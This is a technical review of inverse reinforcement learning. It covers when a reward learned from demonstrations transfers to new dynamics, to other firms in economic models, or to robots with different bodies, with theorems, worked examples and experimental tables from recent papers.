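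Rolland and colleagues tested this question in a grid where a wind of random direction pushes the agent an extra step. Each demonstrator faced a different mix of wind directions. The observer could never recover the whole reward, and demonstrators after the fourth added nothing. But the reward learned from four demonstrators still produced the optimal policy under a mix the observer had not seen. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number four is linked to the number of possible wind directions.

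A second test used an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two firms with different amounts of fluctuation gave a rank of 552, below the required 799. But the weaker condition held for a third firm whose productivity varied at least fifteen times as much. If the observer also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the two firms were enough to determine all three weights exactly.

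### When two environments are almost one

These conditions assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's exact policy in each environment. Cao and colleagues warned that estimation errors could spoil the result if the equations come close to having another solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed a case where this happens.

The first environment is the earlier two-state example, in which only state 1 has a reward and actions have no effect, so the negative of the true reward explains the demonstrator's behavior perfectly. In the second environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.25, except for one action in state 0, which has a slightly higher probability of 0.25 + β. The discount factor is still 0.9, and the randomness bonus has weight 1.

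The second environment therefore gives the observer only one action in one state to learn from. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, but with β = 0.01, a demonstrator with the true reward avoids that action only slightly. It chooses the other one about 50.2% of the time, compared with about 49.8% under the negated reward. An observer would need around 200,000 choices in state 0 to distinguish 50.2% from an even split by two standard errors.

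In a third environment, one action keeps the agent in state 0, and every other choice takes it to state 1 or leaves it there. An agent trained on the negated reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time at each step. Averaged over the two starting states, its transfer loss is about 4.81, including the randomness bonus. All of the loss comes from starting in state 0, since an agent in state 1 can't leave. (The printed definition of this environment attaches the special action to state 1 instead, which would give a loss of about 1.14, so it is probably a misprint.)

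### Measuring the difference as an angle

The rank condition gives only a yes or no, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a measure of how far apart two environments are. The undetectable changes in one environment form a flat subspace of the space of all rewards, like a line or a plane through the origin. Principal angles describe how two such subspaces lie relative to each other. To find them, choose a unit vector v in one subspace and a unit vector w in the other so that the angle between them is as small as possible. Then repeat, each time using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen:

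cos θᵢ = max ⟨v, w⟩

The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second angle, θ₂, is zero if the environments share another undetectable change to the reward, which is exactly when the rank condition fails. If θ₂ is small but not zero, some large change to the reward is undetectable in one environment and nearly undetectable in the other.

With two states, each subspace has only one direction left after the constants are removed, so θ₂ is the angle between two lines. This angle is about 84° for the two buildings with swapped wires and about 0.4° for the example above with β = 0.01.

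Two environments can have very different dynamics and still have a second angle of zero between them. Suppose every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other. The agent spends more time in state 0 in the first, but its actions have no effect in either, so the same changes to the reward are undetectable in both. Environments with nearly identical dynamics, however, always have small angles between them.

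Theorem 3.10 links the second angle to transfer. Suppose that in each of two environments, the demonstrator comes within ε̂ of the best possible score under the learned reward. Then under any target dynamics,

transfer loss ≤ ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ₂/2) )

where η and σ depend on the size of the problem, the discount factor and the randomness bonus. With the same constants, the limit for an angle of 0.4° is roughly 40,000 times as high as for 84°.

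The theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. With the usual randomness bonus, the limit contains the factor exp(2R/(α(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward. If R and α are both 1 and γ is 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe a worst case. With more than two environments, their guarantee uses only the most different pair and does not account for what the others add.

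They also tested the idea on a 6 by 6 grid. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the wind pushed each demonstrator one step further with probability β. They varied β from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to a million per demonstrator. They then trained agents on the learned reward in a grid with a strong south wind, and in a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before.

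Stronger winds increased the second angle and reduced the transfer loss in both target environments, especially the one with the altered actions. More demonstrations brought the learned reward closer to the true one, but the method needed a great many of them, even on a grid of only 36 cells. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting and suggest using a simpler class of rewards.

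### Choosing where to watch

Changing an environment often takes less work than collecting demonstrations. A laboratory can vary the weight of an object a robot handles, and a driving simulator can vary the road conditions, but a skilled person still has to perform every demonstration. That person also has to adapt to each change. If a driver treats an icy road like a dry one, the demonstration reflects a mistaken belief about the road rather than the driver's preferences.

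A learner that chooses environments carefully may need to see the demonstrator in only a few. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner free to set the dynamics can find out everything that behaviour can reveal about the reward in a logarithmic number of experiments. If the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

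*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) presents a practical method for choosing environments. It finds environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst and collects demonstrations there. Rewards learned this way transferred better than those learned in randomly chosen environments, and took fewer demonstrations to learn. But the method has no guarantee, and choosing each environment requires solving many reinforcement learning problems.

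*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a learner that has a fixed set of environments, picks one in each round and sees one or more demonstrations there. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the randomness of the demonstrator's choices is known.

The method relies on a measure of information. For a small change v to the reward, I(v) measures how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in an environment would respond. It is zero for changes that are undetectable there. The learner adds up the information from all rounds so far and calculates what each environment could still contribute:

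gain = max over v of I(v) / I_total(v)

The gain from observing the demonstrator in a new environment is large if behaviour there depends heavily on a part of the reward that earlier demonstrations barely revealed. For the same reason, an agent trained on the current reward estimate could do badly in that environment.

Calculating the gain requires a reasonable estimate of the reward, so the method has two phases. During a warm-up, the learner visits all the environments in rotation. After that, it always chooses the one with the largest gain and updates its estimate after each round.

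Villin and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the worst transfer loss over the set then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the set can reveal. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate. For plain rotation, their limit grows with the number of environments, because the learner keeps returning to environments where it has nothing left to learn.

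In theory, active choice is therefore better only when there are more environments than parts of the reward to learn. Their experiments had fewer environments than parts, so this comparison doesn't explain why active choice did so well.

A target environment outside the set adds a second term to the limit, which depends on how strongly good behaviour there responds to parts of the reward that no environment in the set reveals. Adding the right environments reduces this term, but collecting more demonstrations doesn't. A demonstrator who slightly misunderstands the task, or is more random than the learner assumes, adds another error that more data can't remove.

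### Random environments and mazes

The first experiments used artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in sets of ten. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well, including those that copied the demonstrator's policy. As the sets became more varied, methods given demonstrations from only one environment stopped improving, however many demonstrations they received. Actively choosing environments helped most when some environments in a set were much more distinctive than others. In those sets, the learner mostly chose a few environments whose rewards transferred well on average and the one least like the rest.

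The second experiment used 100 mazes, each a 7-by-7 grid with the same three goals of differing value. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the transfer loss that rotation reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. These figures are for the training mazes, so they measure how quickly the learner covered that set, not how well the reward worked in new mazes.

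The learner often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the accessible cells are equally good.

The warm-up that the proof requires hurt performance. In the most uneven sets of random environments, active choice from the first round gave the best results. A warm-up lasting a third of the budget increased the loss by about 15%, and rotation throughout roughly tripled it. Choosing all the environments in advance worked fairly well in these sets but was worse than rotation in the mazes.

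### A copied policy that did better than a learned reward

Villin and colleagues also tested how well the results of 100 demonstrations carried over to 1,000 new random environments. Actions had fixed outcomes in the training environments but random ones in the new ones. The table gives the largest transfer loss across all 1,000, multiplied by 100. Lower is better. Transfer between any two environments was about equally hard in the "even" sets and varied in difficulty in the "uneven" sets.

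| Method | Training environments available | Loss, even sets | Loss, uneven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | Ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | Ten | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | Ten | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation | Ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Copied policy | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copied policy, trained for robustness | Ten | 4.91 | 24.47 |

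With only one training environment, inferring a reward led to a higher loss than copying the demonstrator's policy. The loss was 18.18 against 15.05 in the even sets and 24.36 against 20.01 in the uneven ones, and these gaps are many times larger than the standard errors. Inferring a reward did worse even though the agent with the learned reward computed a new policy for each new environment, while the copied policy stayed the same.

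This is strong evidence against the idea that a learned reward is more portable than a policy simply because it is a reward. It fits the theory, since many different reward functions can explain a demonstrator's behaviour in a single environment. An agent that optimises the wrong one may also actively exploit the error, which a copied policy can't do.

This result is not evidence that the true reward transfers poorly. All the rewards learned from ten environments transferred better than the policy copied from one environment, by a wide margin in the even sets. In the uneven sets, simple rotation barely beat the copied policy (19.59 against 20.01), and only well-chosen environments gave a clear advantage.

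The angles between pairs of environments would not have predicted this difference between the sets. The paper reports that the second angle averaged 0.03 radians in the even sets and 0.57 in the uneven ones, yet rewards from the even sets transferred much better. Theorem 3.10 shows only that a large angle between two environments is sufficient for good transfer, not that one is necessary. Ten environments can reveal a lot together even if every pair of them is similar.

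The test also favored copying because the true reward had an independent random value for every combination of state and action. An action that earned a high reward during the demonstrations therefore earned the same reward in the new environments, wherever it led. Copying should do worse in tasks where the reward comes from reaching a particular place. It did do worse in the test with the disabled ant, but the learned reward there depended only on the state. This ruled out most of the shaping that could have been folded into the learned reward, and that a second environment would otherwise have been needed to expose.

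## What can be done when the demonstrator was seen in only one environment?

Often nobody can observe the demonstrator in a second environment. If the true reward also depends on actions, one number per state remains undetermined no matter how many demonstrations there are. Some uses of the learned reward are still safe, because in those uses every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to nearly the same behaviour. For other uses, the designer has to add an assumption or look for a policy that does tolerably well under many of the rewards that fit.

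### When the new environment is close to the old one

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved a guarantee for a single demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator comes within ε̂ of the best possible score under the learned reward. Theorem 3.11 then limits the loss in a target environment:

transfer loss ≤ (2/η) · max( 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max )

The constants η and σ are the same as in the theorem for two demonstrators. D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the algorithm may choose from, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the source and the target. This angle should be small, so that whatever the source environment can't reveal has little effect in the target, whereas the angle between two demonstrators' environments should be large.

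More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not D² sin²θ_max, which remains even if the observer knows the demonstrator's exact policy. This is consistent with their 2023 result that lossless transfer to every small variation of the source dynamics cannot be guaranteed unless the designer restricts the class of rewards.

The environments have to be very close for the guarantee to be useful. With n states and k actions,

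sin θ_max ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · √(n/k) · ‖T₁ − T₂‖

where the last factor is the most by which the difference between the two transition matrices can stretch a vector of length one. For a grid of 36 cells with four actions and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 27 times that factor. To be sure that sin θ_max is below 0.1, a designer would need a difference below about 0.004.

This guarantee is compatible with the theorems by Skalse and Abate, which show that transfer can fail completely however small the change in dynamics, because those theorems allow rewards of any size and Theorem 3.11 doesn't. In the earlier merging example, folded shaping with a potential of 50 gave the car 27 too much reward per attempt when the success rate fell from 80% to 20%. If the rate falls only to 79%, the error is 0.9 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.45. A potential of 3,000 would bring the error back to 27, but the learned reward would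 then have to contain values in the thousands, which a modest D rules out.

Theorem 3.11 also covers only rewards that depend on the state and action, which rules out next-state redistribution. Capping the size of rewards would also limit redistribution. On the floor where the agent slips 1% of the time, the misleading reward function gave +199 for a diagonal move. If no reward could exceed 2, the reward for moving straight right would have to be at least about 0.99 to explain the same behaviour, and the agent would go the correct way.

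The limit D must also hold for the true reward. If a driver cares enormously about a rare crash, D must be large enough to include that, which weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also limits the absolute loss, whereas Skalse and Abate measure error relative to the size of the rewards. An agent can therefore satisfy the guarantee and still lose everything at stake in the target environment, if very little is at stake there.

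### Picking one reward from the many that fit

An algorithm has to return a single reward function, so researchers often add a rule, called a normalisation, to select one. A common rule fixes the reward of one action, the anchor action, at a known value, usually zero, in every state. This adds one restriction per state, which is exactly enough to settle the one value per state that the demonstrations leave undetermined.

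Suppose a firm decides each year whether to be open or closed in a market. If it was closed last year, it must pay to open. If it was open, it sells its premises when it closes. The three rewards below differ only by potential shaping with γ = 0.9.

| Choice | Resale value 0 | Resale value 5 | Exit cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | −5.5 | −10 | −1 |
| Stay in | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Leave | 0 | 5 | −5 |
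| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the observed environment, all three reward functions predict the same behaviour. Entering and staying forever is worth −4.6 in every column, so a firm outside stays out. A firm inside gains 1 more by staying than by leaving. An economist who fixes the reward for being closed at zero gets the column with no resale value, and cannot tell from the firm's behaviour whether this is right.

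Now suppose firms in the market face a new risk. Each year, half of those that stay lose their premises and start the next year outside. If the premises have no resale value, staying is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.45) = 0.18 and leaving is worth nothing, so the firm should stay. If the resale value is 5, staying is worth 1.09 and the firm should sell at once. If the true resale value is 5, a receiving agent with the normalised reward will stay and lose 3.91.

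Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known anchor reward "far from innocuous" for this reason. The assumption is more credible when the anchor has a clear meaning, as in work they describe by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. Stopping ends the process for good, so Lee and colleagues could set the reward for stopping and all later rewards to zero. Resale values are harder to guess. In shipping, where prices for new and scrapped ships provide outside evidence, resale values vary dramatically with market conditions.

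### Which predictions survive the choice

Economists have studied this problem closely because they mostly use estimated rewards to predict counterfactual behavior, meaning how people would behave under a different policy. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) worked out when all the rewards that fit the observed choices lead to the same prediction.

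| Change | Same prediction from every fitting reward? |
|---|---|
| Adding amounts fixed in advance to rewards | Yes |
| Removing an action | Yes, with extra conditions if some states disappear too |
| Changing the transition probabilities | Generally not |
| Raising or cutting rewards by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Giving one group another group's rewards | Only in special cases |

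This pattern arises because shaping is harmless only while the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. A flat subsidy of 3.3 for entering the market raises the top row of all three columns by the same amount, so the columns still differ only by shaping and predict the same behaviour. Removing an action rules out some policies without changing how the others compare.

A subsidy covering 60% of the entry cost is different, because it is worth 3.3, 6 or 0.6 depending on the column. With no resale value, entry still doesn't pay. With a resale value of 5, a firm can enter for 4 and sell a year later for a discounted 4.5, so it should enter and leave repeatedly.

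Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated market. Setting the fixed costs of operating to zero made the estimated profits too high. The estimated entry costs and resale values then had to be high too, to account for firms not entering more often. The model fitted the simulated firms' behaviour perfectly but overestimated how much a proportional subsidy would increase turnover. Setting resale values to zero instead led to different errors, and the predicted effect could have the wrong sign.

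They also re-examined a 2013 model of American farmland, in which owners decide whether to plant crops and pay a cost to switch. The original model set some of the switching costs to zero. The researchers rejected those zeros after using land resale prices as independent evidence of the value of each state. The original and corrected models still predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns. But they gave different predictions, some in opposite directions, for the effect of a higher cost of replanting crops, similar to a fertiliser tax.

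Normalising a learned reward does no harm if a designer bans a manoeuvre or adds a known toll on the same roads. These changes are useful but modest, but people usually want a transferable reward for roads with different dynamics.

Restricting the form of the reward can help, provided the assumed form is correct. Several economic studies predict what would happen if market conditions became more volatile, which would change the transition probabilities. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that most of these predictions don't depend on the normalisation if the reward has the functional form the studies assumed.

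Predicting behaviour correctly is also not enough to measure welfare. In the first environment, being in the market is worth 1, 6 or −4 to the firm, depending on the column, although the firm behaves the same way in all three. Liu and Lin (2026) point out in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that even knowing the reward up to a constant doesn't determine absolute welfare. Such a reward does determine an agent's best response in a new environment where the dynamics and the other agents' policies are known.

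Liu and Lin study agents that respond to rivals. They prove that a rival who behaves differently at different times does not serve as a second environment if the reward can depend arbitrarily on the rivals' actions. At least one number per state remains undetermined as long as the underlying transition law stays the same. If the reward depends on rivals only in a restricted way, such as through how many are active, one transition law can be enough.

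Even then, the data may contain very little information. On 241 US airline routes served by both American and Southwest, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the quarters observed, which left little variation for estimating how its presence affected American's payoffs. The most precisely estimated of these effects had an uncertainty interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

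### Solving for the reward and the new policy together

Limited data still cause errors after a designer has chosen a normalisation. The usual procedure learns the reward first, then treats it as exact when planning in the target environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a method that solves for the reward and the plan together.

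They assume an entropy-regularised demonstrator and recorded transitions from both environments, which share their states and actions. The target records contain no rewards and can come from any behaviour. Take the simple case where an anchor action a₀ earns zero, and measure rewards in units of the demonstrator's randomness bonus. The source data then determine a function q₁:

q₁(s, a) = log π(a | s) + γ₁ E₁[ q₁(s′, a₀) ]

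r(s, a) = q₁(s, a) − q₁(s, a₀)

The second line gives the normalised reward. In the target environment, the value of an action is this reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

An estimate of q₁ usually does not satisfy its equation exactly, and the amount by which it misses is called the residual. If the algorithm learns the reward first, the residual passes directly into the reward and then into the target values. The effect is first-order, meaning that halving the residual only halves the resulting error in the target values.

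The joint method enforces both equations in one optimisation. It gives weight to errors in the source equation according to how much they would disturb the target equation. Write M for the step that subtracts the anchor action's value, and q̂₁ for the estimate. Near the solution, the joint method in effect uses the reward

M q̂₁ + M (q₁ − q̂₁) = M q₁

The correction in brackets comes from the residual, because the source equation determines how far q̂₁ is from its solution. For example, if the estimated reward for a treatment is 2.5 but should be 2.0, the correction uses the residual to remove the extra 0.5.

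In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the source dynamics too. If wrong transition probabilities put the solution at 2.1, an error of 0.1 remains under either method. Errors in the estimated target dynamics also remain. Hao and colleagues don't claim that the joint method always does better, since it has to solve a larger problem with the same data. The joint method also doesn't correct a bad normalisation. With unlimited data, both methods reach the same answer, which is wrong if the anchor reward is wrong.

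The guarantees also require the source data to cover the situations that would arise if someone kept taking the anchor action, and the demonstrator must take that action often enough. Both the source and target data must cover the situations the best target policy would encounter, so neither guarantee applies if that policy leads to states the demonstrator never entered. When these conditions hold, the upper limits on the loss shrink with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving them takes sixteen times as much data from both environments.

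Hao and colleagues tested the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of three treatments. The anchor action was to give no treatment. They created the target environment by changing the clinical dynamics, the discount factor and the randomness bonus, and had 25,000 episodes of 20 steps from it. The table gives results with 2,500 source episodes, averaged over ten datasets and ten training runs on each. Value error is the mean squared error in the estimated values of the target states.

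| Weight on randomness in target | Loss, reward first | Loss, joint | Value error, reward first | Value error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.38 | 6.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.77 | 6.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.60 | 2.87 |

The joint method cut the value error by about 90% but the transfer loss by only 1–4%. Nearly all of the value error came from misjudging how well the chosen treatments would turn out, rather than from choosing different treatments. A policy depends only on how the actions in each state compare, so an error that shifts all their estimated values equally doesn't change it. The joint method would greatly improve a hospital's forecasts of outcomes but, in this simulation, would barely improve its choice of treatments.

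A variant that started from the reward-first solution and learned a correction had almost the same transfer loss as the joint method (0.168 with the lowest randomness). But its reward had a mean squared error of 18.62, compared with 4.76 for the joint method and 5.63 for the reward-first method. Its estimates for the no-treatment action were poor, and the algorithm subtracts them from every other estimate in the same state.

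### Hedging across all the rewards that fit

Instead of trusting one normalisation, a designer can keep all the rewards that fit and choose a policy with the whole set in mind. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever has the smallest loss in the worst case:

min over x of max over r of L(r, x)

Here r ranges over the fitting rewards, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. For planning in a new environment, x is a policy and L is the transfer loss. They call the resulting worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that purpose. If it is too large, the designer should collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

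In the market where firms may lose their premises, staying loses at most 3.91 across the three rewards in the table, and this worst case occurs when the resale value is 5. Leaving loses up to 4.27, which occurs when exit costs 5. Staying is therefore the more cautious choice, although the margin is small and neither option is safe.

No single algorithm solves this problem for every purpose. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one given policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences between the two policies' scores across all rewards that satisfy the constraints, then returns the midpoint. The greatest possible error is half the distance between those two values. They prove that, with high probability, the error exceeds this limit by at most a chosen margin ε. The amount of data sufficient for this guarantee grows polynomially with the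 size of the problem and with 1/ε. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the constraints with room to spare.

Their example is a three-lane road on which a person called Alice prefers passing over some objects to others. The algorithm received one set of demonstrations, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of paths. It had to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Rewards consistent with the data gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82. Picking any one of those rewards arbitrarily could have given an error as large as 1.64.

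Halving the worst-case error is an improvement, but the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback were not enough to establish which policy Alice prefers. An honest answer would have been to ask her for more. The algorithm's main benefit here is that it reports this uncertainty, which a method that returns one fitting reward does not.

Planning for the worst case can be too cautious, and it is often hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, minimise the average loss over the fitting rewards instead. This turns out to be simple, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. Its average value over many rewards is therefore its value under the average reward r̄:

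average loss of π = average of the best achievable values − V(π; r̄)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, so the agent only has to plan with r̄, which is called the centroid.

The average of the three rewards for the firm is the reward with no resale value. An agent that plans with that reward stays in the market, with an average loss of 1.30, compared with 1.48 for leaving.

Both kinds of hedging need a limit on the size of the rewards, as in Theorem 3.11, because the set of fitting rewards is unbounded and every policy could otherwise lose an unlimited amount. But the limit affects the answer. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards with values between −1 and 1 isn't neutral, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards than others. Equal weighting amounts to assuming, before seeing any demonstrations, that the demonstrator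 is more likely to follow those policies.

They construct weightings without this bias for optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, and derive an exact formula for the centroid in each case. They also prove that an algorithm can estimate the centroid efficiently from recorded demonstrations alone.

Such a weighting is neutral about which policy the demonstrator will follow, but it still assumes something about which rewards are plausible once the policy is known. The firm's decision depends on that assumption. If the designer knows that leaving the market never costs anything and drops the third column, the average resale value rises to 2.5, and the firm should leave.

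## Can a reward pass between agents with different bodies or senses?

The theory so far assumes that both agents have the same states and actions, which two robots rarely do. A reward learned from one robot may be undefined in situations the other encounters, or may depend on a movement or measurement the other lacks. The usual remedy is to write the reward in terms both agents share, such as an object's distance from its destination. This can work well, and recent systems that score robots from video can score robots they weren't trained on. But a feature that tracks success for one body can reward the wrong behavior in another.

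### Missing states, actions and measurements

Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, work with two simulated runners, a four-legged ant and a two-legged half-cheetah. The ant's state is a list of 27 numbers, mostly joint angles and speeds, while the half-cheetah's has 17. A reward network built for the ant's 27 numbers can't process the half-cheetah's 17. Padding the shorter list with zeros would make it fit, but the output would be meaningless because forward speed is entry 13 for the ant and entry 8 for the half-cheetah.

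Rewards that depend on actions have the same problem. A penalty on the force at an arm's seventh joint can't be computed for an arm with six. A state-only reward avoids this, but it can't penalise effort directly.

A reward can also depend on something the receiving agent can't sense, such as the gap behind a car with no rear sensor. During training, a designer can often measure the gap with a simulator or an outside camera and use it to compute the reward. The finished policy doesn't need the reward, but it can respond only to what its own sensors detect, so the car may still merge badly. An agent that plans or keeps learning while in use has to compute the reward itself.

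### Where would an extension come from?

Arora and Doshi suggest that a learned reward probably "simply needs to be extended" to any new states. However, the demonstrations contain no direct evidence about states the demonstrator could not enter. Suppose the demonstrators merged on a road without a hard shoulder, but the receiving car's road has one. Rewards of −5 and +5 per step on the shoulder both fit the demonstrations. With +5 and γ = 0.9, staying on the shoulder forever is worth 50, so a car that earns 10 for merging would never merge.

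Extending the reward therefore requires an assumption or new information. A neural network extends the reward automatically, but its outputs for unfamiliar states can be badly wrong, as in the two-room grid. A person can instead specify the missing values, demonstrate the task in the new states, or compare examples of behaviour there.

Another option is to describe all states by the same features. Arora and Doshi write the reward as a weighted sum:

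R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

Each φ measures one feature, such as the gap to the next car, and each w is its learned weight. The reward can then be computed for any new state whose features can be measured. But the demonstrations must also contain enough information to determine the weights. The rescue robots shared all their features, yet the Crawler still chose badly when it used the Walker's weights.

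When the two agents have different kinds of state, each body i needs its own way of computing the features:

Rᵢ(s) = r(φᵢ(s))

The function r is the part that transfers. Transferring it assumes that the features include everything the goal depends on and that φᵢ measures the same thing for every body. Designers can choose suitable features by hand for simple tasks, but for more complex ones, researchers try to learn them.

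### Learning the shared features

Gui and Doshi's method, TraIRL, learns features from demonstrations in two or more source environments. In their main example, ants run with different pairs of legs disabled. The legs move differently in each case, but the torso moves much the same way, so a reward that depends on the torso should carry over to an ant with another pair disabled.

The method learns which information to keep from each state, without the torso being specified in advance. An encoder network compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers, the abstract state, which has 16 entries for the ant. All the sources share this encoder, but each has its own decoder, which is trained to reconstruct the original state. A discriminator learns to tell the demonstrators' abstract states from the learners'. Its training also updates the encoder, so that the abstract state keeps what distinguishes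 good behaviour from bad. A small reward network then learns to give higher values to the abstract states that the discriminator associates with the demonstrators. The learners train on this reward, and the cycle repeats.

Gui and Doshi changed one entry of the state at a time to find out what the encoder had learned. Forward speed affected the abstract state most for both the ant and the half-cheetah, which is sensible for a running task.

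The table compares TraIRL with I2L, which was designed for changes in dynamics and was the strongest competing method in the main tests. TraIRL had 50 demonstrations from each of two source environments. The last column gives the score of an expert trained in the target environment.

| Source bodies | Receiving body | TraIRL | I2L | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetahs with front or rear leg disabled | Healthy half-cheetah | 5,835 | 4,513 | 6,420 |
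| Ants with legs 1, 2 or 0, 3 disabled | Ant with legs 1, 3 disabled | 2,918 | 2,585 | 3,369 |
| Ants with legs 1, 2 or 0, 3 disabled | Ant with legs 0, 2 disabled | 3,157 | 2,618 | 3,591 |
| Ants with legs 0, 1 or 0, 3 disabled | Ant with only leg 0 working | 152 | 150 | 1,655 |

In the first three rows, agents trained with TraIRL's reward reached 87–91% of the expert's score without any demonstrations from the target. The reward had to be learned from more than one source. When it was learned only from the half-cheetah with a disabled rear leg, agents scored 533 with a disabled front leg and 3,159 with healthy legs.

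In the last row, leg 0 was disabled in both sources and was the only working leg in the target. A reward that depended only on the torso wouldn't be affected by which leg pushes. So either the abstraction kept information about the legs, or a one-legged ant moves its torso in ways that weren't in the reward network's training data. One demonstration from the target raised the score to 1,397.

All four rows involve a familiar body with some joints that don't respond, which is formally a change in dynamics. Gui and Doshi also tried a real change of body, from ant to half-cheetah, keeping the learned reward but training a new encoder. To align the two bodies' abstract states, they decoded each half-cheetah abstract state as if it belonged to an ant, re-encoded the result, and penalised any difference from the original. With one half-cheetah demonstration, the method scored 5,379, or 84% of the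 expert's score. Without one, it scored 4,822, but the designers had to specify that success meant high forward speed, which is most of what the reward was supposed to convey.

The advantage over I2L also depends on tuning. Lowering the weight on the discriminator's smoothness penalty from 10 to 1 improved both source scores but cut the target score, on the healthy half-cheetah, from 5,835 to 3,228. A designer who could see only the source scores would have picked the wrong setting. Halving another weight lowered the target score to 4,541, about the same as I2L with its default settings.

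Gui and Doshi's theorem about when transfer works doesn't bound the transfer loss, because its definition of a transferable reward leaves out the policy an agent would learn from that reward in the target environment. They call a reward transferable if the policy it produces in a source environment visits abstract states about as often as the best policy does in the target.

### Rewards from videos of other bodies

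Video is another kind of shared description, because even two robots with nothing in common internally can be filmed doing the same task. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) learned rewards from videos of four simulated bodies sweeping three pieces of debris into a zone. Three of the bodies were sticks of different lengths, and the fourth was a two-armed gripper. The long stick could sweep all the debris at once, while the short stick and the gripper often had to move one piece at a time.

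An encoder turned each video frame into a list of 32 numbers. To train it, the researchers picked a frame from one video, found the most similar moment in another, and then looked for the most similar moment back in the first. The encoder learned to make this round trip end where it began. That encourages it to represent how far the task has progressed, whatever the body or its speed. The reward for a state s is

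r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ(s) is the encoded frame, g is the average encoding of the videos' final frames, and κ sets the scale. An agent earns more as the scene comes to look more like a finished task. Only the reward used images. The policy received positions and angles, so the two didn't need the same senses.

In one study, researchers left out each of four bodies in turn, learned a reward from the other three, and used it to train the missing body. In all four cases, the new agent learned better than it did with rewards learned by competing methods. In some cases, it also learned faster than with the true reward, which it received only at the end. Videos of people pushing an object also helped a simulated robot arm learn the same task. But the videos showed only successes, and no real robot learned from the rewards.

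*Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) rewards robot hands for following the movements that a model of human motion predicts. In simulated grasping and lifting with three different hands, this reward worked about as well as a detailed one that used privileged information. Hands with more joints needed a lower maximum learning rate.

### Reward models on unfamiliar robots

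Since 2025, researchers have built reward models that take a video and a written instruction and estimate how well a robot is doing. These models learn from labelled videos rather than by IRL, but they raise the same question of whether a reward learned from some bodies works for others.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. It learned to estimate progress in successful attempts and to judge which of two attempts was better. They tested it on 976 new recordings of six bodies, three of which were absent from the training data. Its ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts correlated at 0.64 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best rival scored 0.50. When trained without the comparisons and the failed attempts, the model scored 0.31.

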